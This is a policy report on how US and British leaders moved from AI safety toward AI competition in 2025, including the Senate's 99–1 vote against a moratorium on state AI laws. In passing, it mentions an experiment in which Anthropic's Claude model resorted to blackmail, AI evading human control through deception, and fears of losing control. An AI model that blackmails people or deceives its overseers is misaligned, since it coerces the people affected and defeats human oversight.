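# Renewed concern about AI risk among political and public leaders in 2025

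## The shift from AI safety to AI competition, 2024–2025

In 2023 the governments of the United States, Britain and about two dozen other countries presented advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology of great promise whose dangers they urgently had to manage. By summer 2025 the US government presented AI mainly as a race to win, above all against China, and Britain had moved partway in the same direction. The change took place over 2024 and 2025, and the clearest signs of it came between January and July 2025.

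Despite the shift toward competition, US senators, state legislators, attorneys general, clergy, scientists and the heads of some AI companies continued or began to warn about AI during 2025. Without knowing how far the shift went, it is hard to judge whether they were the start of a reversal or a minority that had never changed its mind. In several places, the shift went less far than the speeches of the time suggest.

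These people all belong to an elite, meaning people whose position lets them shape policy or public debate. Their statements are easy to find in speeches, letters and press releases, but making a statement demands little of them, and they fit what they say to their audience. Their use of formal power, such as signing an order, casting a vote or bringing a lawsuit, is usually better evidence of their priorities because it demands more of them and affects other people. Their private beliefs are seldom observable. A minister who fears a disaster may keep quiet for the sake of a trade deal, and a company head may find it useful to sound worried without being so. Leaders' statements can also conflict with their actions, as they often did in 2025.

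### The starting point in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden White House that they would test the security of their models before release and share information about risks, according to the privacy group EPIC in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Two days later 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Around the time of the summit, Britain launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models,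 and announced a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to ministers' statements to the UK Parliament.

Most of the vocabulary of the later debate was in place by then. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses much the same definition, describing them as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, through deliberate misuse or a failure of control. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass deaths or very large damage from AI, including damage that follows when humans lose control of it.

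Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

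Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The governments at Bletchley did not use the word, though open letters from scientists and company heads had already warned the public that spring about losing control to smarter machines.

Little of this was binding. The companies' promises were voluntary, the declaration created no legal duties, and a later president could revoke the executive order. The 2023 measures were therefore easy to undo, and the shift away from them was smaller than a retreat from strict regulation would have been.

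### The repeal of the Biden order

Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and gave no reason related to AI. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the text the White House later sent to Congress, lists it fifty-ninth among 78 orders and memoranda, between one on Covid vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening paragraph is a complaint about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". Because Trump was revoking his predecessor's work in bulk, the revocation alone is weak evidence that he had weighed the dangers of AI and found them small.

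Trump gave his reasoning three days later in an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

Trump ordered a review of agencies' actions under Biden instead of cancelling them all. Three officials, including the new special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, were to identify any that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. A testing programme could continue if no one involved in the review judged it an obstacle.

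### The Paris summit

The third summit in the Bletchley series, after Seoul in 2024, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its French hosts dropped "safety" from the name and called it the AI Action Summit.

Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he named four aims: to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free from ideological bias, and make it a source of jobs.

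Vance made two arguments against regulation. His economic argument was that rules made too early would deter innovators from taking risks and could kill an industry just as it took off. His other argument was that the people who ask most loudly for safety rules are very often those who already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a proposed rule would serve the public or the incumbent. That is a reason to distrust certain advocates of regulation, but not to think the dangers are unreal. Someone who shares Vance's distrust of very large companies could just as well conclude that government should watch them more closely, as parts of the American right did within months.

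Vance also expressed reservations in the speech. He promised American workers a say in every major federal decision on AI, and said the administration would stop authoritarian governments from stealing AI and chips and using them for surveillance and military intelligence. Near the end, in the passage that RedState quoted in *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), he said his message did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", adding that "focus matters". He focused on the danger of rival states using AI and did not discuss models escaping human control.

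Emmanuel Macron, the French president, took the other side on regulation and told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The summit then produced a joint statement, which the US and Britain refused to sign. The press reported that 60 countries backed it. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) does have 60 names, but only 58 are states, including China, India and the Vatican. The other two are the European Union and the African Union Commission.

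The text contained little about AI safety, so the two refusals to sign it are hard to read as a rejection of AI safety. The signatories listed as priorities wider access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They praised the work of Bletchley and Seoul on safety but did not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm from frontier models. The one risk they singled out for continued work was the risk to "information integrity".

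Britain's stated objection was of this kind. Baroness Twycross, a government minister, wrote in a letter to another peer that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025) added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and still intended to introduce AI legislation. The US gave no reasons. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, concluded that the two governments had apparently declined to sign for opposite reasons.

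Observers disagreed about how far to believe Britain's explanation for its refusal. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, suggested that the refusal could be a defence of the Bletchley legacy. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that it put Britain's credibility on safe AI at risk, while UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed it as a way to keep working closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to identify what in the text the government objected to. Downing Street insisted that the decision was not about the US and rested on the national interest. Public evidence cannot settle whether ministers also wanted to please Washington.

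### Two institutes change their names

Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth and announced a partnership with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, to explore uses of AI in public services. He also said the institute's work "won't change".

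The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle assigned to other programmes in his department. It gained a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* saw a shift from safety to national security. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied in effect that it had focused on security from the start.

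The British position on catastrophic risk barely changed. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute's work covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also cited Bengio's report on the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that Britain could not ignore this. Loss of control therefore remained on the British agenda after the institute changed its name.

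The American renaming had a harsher tone. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security". The centre also took on two competitive tasks, assessing rival states' AI systems and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

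CAISI was still to test models. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" probably matters because it directs attention to harms that a tester can show with a present-day model. Lutnick, unlike Kyle, did not mention loss of control.

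MacKenzie's article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the old institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie's reading, while the stated purpose supports Carvao's. Budget or staffing figures for the testing work would have been better evidence, but neither the British nor the American announcement included them.

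### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and its full title begins "Winning the Race".

The first part of the plan, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is largely about removing obstacles to AI. It describes Biden's order as the forerunner of an "onerous regulatory regime". It proposes that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and that officials review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, opened under Biden. It also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risk.

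The plan also addressed state AI laws. It recommended that federal agencies with AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective, but said Washington should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. This falls short of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, because a state that loses funding can still enforce its law. The plan also called for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's legal duties, a possible step toward preemption. Trump returned to the subject in an executive order later that year.

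America's AI Action Plan nonetheless covers much of what worried safety researchers in 2023. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes the behaviour of any given system hard to predict. It proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. It also calls for better methods of evaluating models and for meetings on the subject at least twice a year.

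The final part covers international policy and security. The White House's overview, *AI Action Plan*, lists biosecurity and evaluating national security risks in frontier models among its aims. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would carry out those evaluations with the developers.

The justification had changed more than the research agenda. Biden had listed safety first among eight principles, which also included workers' rights, civil rights and privacy. Trump's plan called for research on interpretability and control on the grounds that a military cannot rely on unpredictable systems and that breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. Researchers working on control could find support under either president, but those working on algorithmic discrimination could not find it under Trump, at least not under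 that name.

Americans for Responsible Innovation found six areas in which the White House's AI Action Plan would increase oversight or reduce risk. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock, 2025), put the section on evaluating frontier models at the top of its list of promising recommendations. These were only recommendations, however, and Bullock noted that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency decisions that put it into practice.

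## Three readings of the concern that remained

People who followed American AI policy in 2025 drew different conclusions from the same hearings, letters and votes. Some thought the country was about to reverse the shift toward competition. Others thought the people still warning about AI were a minority whom the White House and most of the industry had left behind. A third group thought politicians were worried mainly about AI's effects on children, jobs, copyright, electricity bills and the powers of the states.

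Campaigners benefit from describing a growing movement, while officials who want fewer rules benefit from saying that the people who are worried are few or mistaken. The arguments are still worth considering in their strongest form, because each is based on actual events.

### A reversal was coming

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Mark Beall, who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was the familiar contest with China for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. The other was a race toward superintelligence, which Beall (2025) described as "humanity against time and our own creation". On this view a politician could want to beat China and still fear losing control of AI, so the warnings could spread among people who intended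 to keep competing.

Several members responded similarly. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and compared its rogue machines to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). He was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Another Republican, Neal Dunn, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model resorted to blackmail.

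Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published in an AI policy newsletter that week, described the mood as "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable" than the alarm of spring 2023. Its writer admitted that this might be wishful thinking, since Congress seemed ready to pass the moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Abby Babby (2025) was less guarded in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, writing that the "Overton window", the range of opinions a politician can safely hold, "is rapidly shifting in DC". Babby pointed to a letter against the moratorium from 250 policymakers, half from each party.

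Days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Beall said afterwards that he could not recall the technology industry suffering such a defeat in recent years.

People well to the left of most Republicans on the committee described the same change. On 10 June, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that most Americans now thought it "common sense" to regulate the AI industry. In July, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said that a "much broader and more diverse coalition" had formed within a few months.

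Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, made the claim most boldly. In *AI Is the Issue of Our Time* (2025), a column for the conservative site Townhall, he wrote that critics of the industry already had "a mandate from the people". He cited the agreement between Barack Obama and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, as proof of a "huge bipartisan coalition". The next month the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, also found "a clear mandate" in its polling. In *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter about its October statement, the institute wrote, "A political realignment is happening right before our eyes."

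The case for a reversal therefore rested on a coalition that belonged to neither party, a public that agreed with it, and a technology that would keep getting stronger. The last of these made the case a forecast. If alarm had faded after 2023 because the dangers seemed distant, each more capable model, and each experiment like the one Dunn cited, would make them seem closer. Steinhauser was less certain than his talk of a mandate suggests. He ended the same column by warning that if the industry's critics did not unite, the war "may already be lost". Technology companies and investors had just committed $200 million to political groups including super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

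### A minority view persisted

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who sympathises with safety advocates, thought in February that they were losing. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, he argued that the advocates had succeeded in 2023 because they reached politicians first. Leaders such as Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, knew little about AI and welcomed experts who could explain it, and the experts included their warnings in the explanation. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, or believed they did, and Republicans associated AI safety with Biden.

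Leicht then looked for other ways to make politicians care. A cause can win priority through vocal public support, through adoption by a major party, or by carrying so little political risk that both parties can pass it quietly. He found that AI safety had none of these advantages. People supported safety rules when pollsters asked, but did not name AI safety among the issues they cared about most. Democrats had barely objected to Vance's speech in Paris. The measures carried political risk because opponents could describe them as a gift to China.

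The officials in charge of AI at the White House thought events had refuted the warnings. On 9 August, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity. In the full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised. He concluded that power over AI would stay dispersed and that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

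Sacks was describing AI as it stood in one month of 2025, and he conceded that the situation could change. His observations were evidence against a sudden take-off by a single company, but they did not show that several companies advancing side by side would keep control of what they built. His job, however, mattered more to his influence than the quality of his argument did. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, likewise called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

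In November Sacks went further and claimed that billionaires from the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good) had funded a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that manufactured the public's distrust with $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). If that were true, polls and open letters would mostly reflect a few donors' spending.

Similar signs came from outside the White House. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) noted that the G7 had issued a statement on AI that did not use the word "safety". Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* reported in November that the partnership of left and right had "fallen apart". Douglas Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said in the article that Trump's populist supporters seemed to have lost their influence over his policy. The alliance had formed to break up technology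 monopolies, so its collapse is only indirect evidence about attitudes to AI.

By December many safety advocates felt much the same about their influence. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced a piece for *MIT Technology Review* based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but remained convinced of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, said that AI policy "seems to be getting worse". This is consistent with concern persisting among a minority, although the interviewees also counted a new California law and fresh interest in Congress as progress. On 12 December the newsletter Transformer, which had found the mood "more durable" in June, headlined its weekly briefing "We're in the dumbest timeline". Trump had signed an executive order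 on AI that week, and New York's governor had cut back a state safety bill.

### The concern was about other things

A week after its hopeful article on the June hearing, the newsletter Transformer published a more sceptical one, *Who really won the moratorium fight?* In it, the journalist Shakeel Hashim credited safety groups with helping to defeat the moratorium but thought the result was better seen as "a victory for anti-tech groups".

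Hashim's evidence was a deal accepted by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She had agreed to a five-year moratorium when she believed that it would exempt rules on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. She withdrew after lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI found that the text might not exempt them, and after Bannon and others lobbied her office. Hashim thought that a moratorium covering only rules on extreme risks would have passed. Nobody can test that, and Blackburn was only one of a hundred senators, but the deal showed that she cared more about protecting children and artists than about the rules she was willing to give up.

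The rest of the opposition had equally mixed motives. The Markup (2025) listed the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the moratorium's opponents. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, quoted Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, who feared that the moratorium would undo a law she had just helped pass to protect children. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene called it a violation of states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors opposed the moratorium but supported the AI race, endorsing Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" in the same letter in which they refused to give up their states' powers.

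Some of the industry's critics rejected the idea of catastrophic risk outright. Roger McNamee, an investor, told Woolf that companies talked about doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their product seem revolutionary. He saw no way that a statistical process applied to stored data could threaten human existence, except by putting so many people out of work that they revolted.

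AI's use of electricity made still more people concerned. Looking back from 2026, Schneier described in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* how residents of Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina, Michigan and other states were fighting data centres because of energy costs and environmental damage. Both progressives and Trump voters took part, but the opposition was still local.

Research on persuasion suggests the same. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rose when messages dealt with lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health. The summary from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank involved in the study, reports a message test with 1,063 respondents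 and singles out jobs and children. However, the study examined what moves the public, and politicians may have different fears.

### How the readings combine

The finding that politicians worried mostly about children and jobs is compatible with either a reversal or a persistent minority, because it identifies what the concern was about but not how strong it was or how it was changing.

Hashim combined it with persistence. He thought safety groups could win when stronger groups happened to want the same thing, but that their interests would often diverge, and success would then be "rather distant". Leicht had warned in February that such alliances, for example with environmentalists opposed to data centres, would bring only small victories and leave the safety movement with its allies' reputation.

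In a June column, Steinhauser (2025) treated public anxiety about everything "from job loss to national security threats" as an opportunity for conservatives to act. His colleague Peyton Hornberger described "two big buckets" of concern within a single movement, immediate harms and existential or long-term risks. After the June hearing, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, likewise described loss of control, mass unemployment and the race with China as "interlocking challenges". On this account, a legislator who came to the subject because a chatbot harmed a child might later vote for rules on catastrophic risk. This account and Hashim's differ on whether that happens.

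### Four questions that separate them

Laws and bills can help show what the concern was about. Duties concerning mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control would be evidence that catastrophic risk mattered in its own right, especially if sponsors refused to trade those duties away. If sponsors gave them up and kept the protections for children, artists or workers, that would support Hashim's view. The content of the rules does little to distinguish a reversal from a persistent minority, since a small group and a growing coalition may ask for identical rules.

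A separate test is whether the concern led to rules that bind companies. A law with penalties, a court order or a condition on public money binds a company, while a letter, a hearing or a bill that dies in committee does not. New, enforceable duties on the developers of frontier AI would support the reading of a reversal. Many proposals and few laws would support persistence, as would laws that passed only after sponsors had removed whatever the companies disliked, or that required only what companies already did. If binding rules multiplied but dealt only with chatbots and minors, there would have been a reversal on nearby harms but not on catastrophic risk. The defeat of the moratorium is hard to place, because it left states free to regulate without obliging any developer to do anything. As Kak said in July, "It’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want".

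The third question is whether the concern reached the people who make the decisions, above all the president and his advisers, those who set budgets, and the heads of the companies that train the models. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative populist think tank, told Axios that some White House staff shared his worries about AI companies' market power and addictive products, but that the people the president listened to did not. Such private sympathy fits persistence. An executive order, a larger testing budget or a delayed release would favour a reversal if the decision-maker cited catastrophic risk as the reason and gave something up to act on it. If presidents and company heads acted only on electricity prices or child safety, that would again favour the view that the concern was about other things. The answer may also differ by place, since governors and state attorneys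 general have real power of their own and could change course even if the federal government did not.

The concern's survival would not by itself show a reversal, because a persistent minority survives too. A reversal would require new people to keep joining, and to stay through a disappointing model release or an election in which the industry spent heavily against them. It would also require voters to rank AI among the issues that decide their vote, not just tell pollsters that they approve of regulation. If a minority had merely persisted, the signatories and sponsors would be largely the same people each year. If the concern was mainly about nearby harms, it would rise and fall with layoffs, electricity bills and cases of injured children, whether or not the models became more dangerous. A disaster caused by AI could upset all of these expectations, but Leicht doubted that anyone should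 count on a useful warning, since AI "could go well up until it goes really badly".

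## The Senate's 99–1 vote and the federal attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The few exceptions were for laws that apply regardless of technology and laws that make AI easier to develop or use. The Markup, using a count by Stanford researchers, reported that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016. In California the moratorium threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals.

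Supporters argued that 50 different sets of state rules would make compliance harder and slow American companies down. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the measure was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, also supported it. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it.

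### A ban becomes a condition on broadband money

Republicans used a budget bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in practice. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget out of such a bill. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, states would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI laws to remain eligible for additional money from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, decided on 21 June that this version could stay in the bill, CFO Dive reported.

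In principle, a state could now turn down the money and keep enforcing its AI laws. The two sides disagreed about how much funding that state would lose. The new funding was $500 million, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording held the programme's whole $42 billion "hostage". Opponents feared that federal officials could take back earlier awards from a state that accepted the new money and then broke the condition.

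By late June the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

The letter of 27 June from 17 Republican governors was probably harder for Republican senators to ignore. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and asked the leaders of both chambers, John Thune and Mike Johnson, to remove "one small portion" of it. The governors of Thune's South Dakota and Johnson's Louisiana both signed. The signatories gave as examples of good state law Arkansas's rules on copyright, on the use of a person's likeness and on sexually explicit AI images of real people,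 and a Utah law requiring that people be told when they are dealing with AI. They objected that Congress would suspend such protections for ten years and offer only "as-yet-unwritten regulations" instead. They accepted that the country was competing with China on AI, but wrote that it should not sacrifice its people's health, safety and prosperity to win. They did not mention catastrophic risk.

### The deal and its collapse

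At the end of June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the moratorium's Republican opponents. Their amendment of 29 June, *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (Bill Sponsor, 2025), shortened the pause from ten years to five and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, but kept the link to broadband money. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

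Opponents immediately attacked the new wording. It barred state laws that placed burdens on the use of AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, warned of a flood of lawsuits over the term "burden". Cantwell said the wording would give AI and social media companies a "brand-new shield" against litigation and state regulation. Bannon and others had lobbied Blackburn, and lawyers had warned her that the exceptions might fail. She abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it.

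Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had already introduced an amendment on 30 June to remove the whole provision. By the end of that day, Blackburn was a lead sponsor of the same proposal, with Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine. Blackburn told the Senate that it had repeatedly failed to pass laws on new technology, including her own bills on privacy and on AI copies of artists, but that the states had succeeded.

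The Senate voted at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), during 27 hours of continuous voting. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records the result as 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote against removal. The Senate then passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium.

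### What the 99 votes measured

Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium had wanted it, including Cruz, who had written the provision. The House had also passed it only weeks before. Some observers still saw the vote as a measure of how widely the moratorium was opposed. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was among voters and legislators in both parties, as Gross (2025) reported in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*. Schneier later described Congress as "essentially unanimous" against the moratorium.

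Cruz's vote makes sense given how the other senators were likely to vote. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. The other 47 senators, Democrats and the independents who sit with them, were united against the moratorium and needed four Republicans to remove it. According to Andrews, four Republicans, including Blackburn, had spoken against it from the beginning. If she had kept to the deal and the other three had still opposed the moratorium, the Senate would have split 50 to 50, and Vance could have broken the tie in favour of the moratorium.

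Once Blackburn changed sides again, the moratorium was going to fail, and a Republican who voted to keep it would have been opposing a governor, an attorney general or a parents' group at home. Supporters lost nothing by joining the majority and could try again later. Cruz blamed the failure partly on "outside interests". Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

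There may have been more than four Republican opponents. Collins sponsored the successful amendment, and the Congressional Record lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor. Andrews names only Blackburn among the original four, so Collins and Murkowski may not have been in that group. If neither was, there were at least six opponents, and a deal with Blackburn alone would not have saved the provision. A reasonable estimate of the firm opposition is therefore 51 to 53 senators. Others may have disliked the moratorium and kept quiet, especially in the governors' states, but a vote taken after the outcome was clear cannot show how many.

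The moratorium might also have failed in the House. Some members, including Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, said they would not support the final bill if it came back with the moratorium in it. The House passed the final bill by 218 to 214, so two Republicans could have defeated it by changing sides.

Even by this lower count, the White House's technology advisers and some of the country's largest companies lost, though narrowly, in a chamber that their allies controlled. The vote rejected one version of preemption. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell also looked forward to a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI while protecting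 consumers.

### The reasons opponents gave

Before the vote, Cantwell's side collected statements from ten opponents in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Her own statement after the vote is in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The table sorts the reasons in these eleven statements and in Blackburn's. For the governors, it uses their whole letter. Six of the twelve statements contain more than one of these reasons, and three are too general to fit any category.

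| Reason | Statements, out of 12 | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, patients, and victims of fraud or discrimination | 6 | Governors, Cantwell, state legislators, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, American Association for Justice, Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Children | 5 | Governors, Blackburn, Heritage Foundation, American Economic Liberties Project, American Association for Justice |
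| Artists, copyright and likeness | 4 | Governors, Blackburn, state legislators, American Association for Justice |
| The states' constitutional role, or their record of acting where Congress had not | 3 | Governors, Blackburn, Heritage Foundation |
| The power of large technology companies | 3 | Blackburn, Heritage Foundation, American Economic Liberties Project |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | None |

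The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wrote about individual victims' right to sue when AI systems injure or kill people. Greene came closer to describing a risk to humanity as a whole when she wrote after the vote that "humans are safe for now".

Cantwell's side chose statements likely to persuade senators, so these are not a random sample. An opponent who feared losing control of AI might well have talked about children instead. Organisations concerned with AI safety also worked against the moratorium. However, the deal with Blackburn supports the same conclusion as the table, since its reported terms contained no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. On this evidence, Hashim was right that the vote was mainly a victory for people with other concerns.

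The governors, Blackburn, the Heritage Foundation and the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, also complained that Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them. This objection does not rule out preemption as part of a federal law with its own protections, an idea that negotiators in Congress took up in 2026.

### Trump's order of December 2025

The House leadership tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, told Punchbowl News on 17 November that he and his colleagues were seeking support for adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill (the NDAA). The next day Trump called on Congress to "put it in the NDAA" or pass a separate bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the idea "a poison pill".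 The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter dated 26 November to the leaders of both parties, opposing the defence-bill plan and related proposals.

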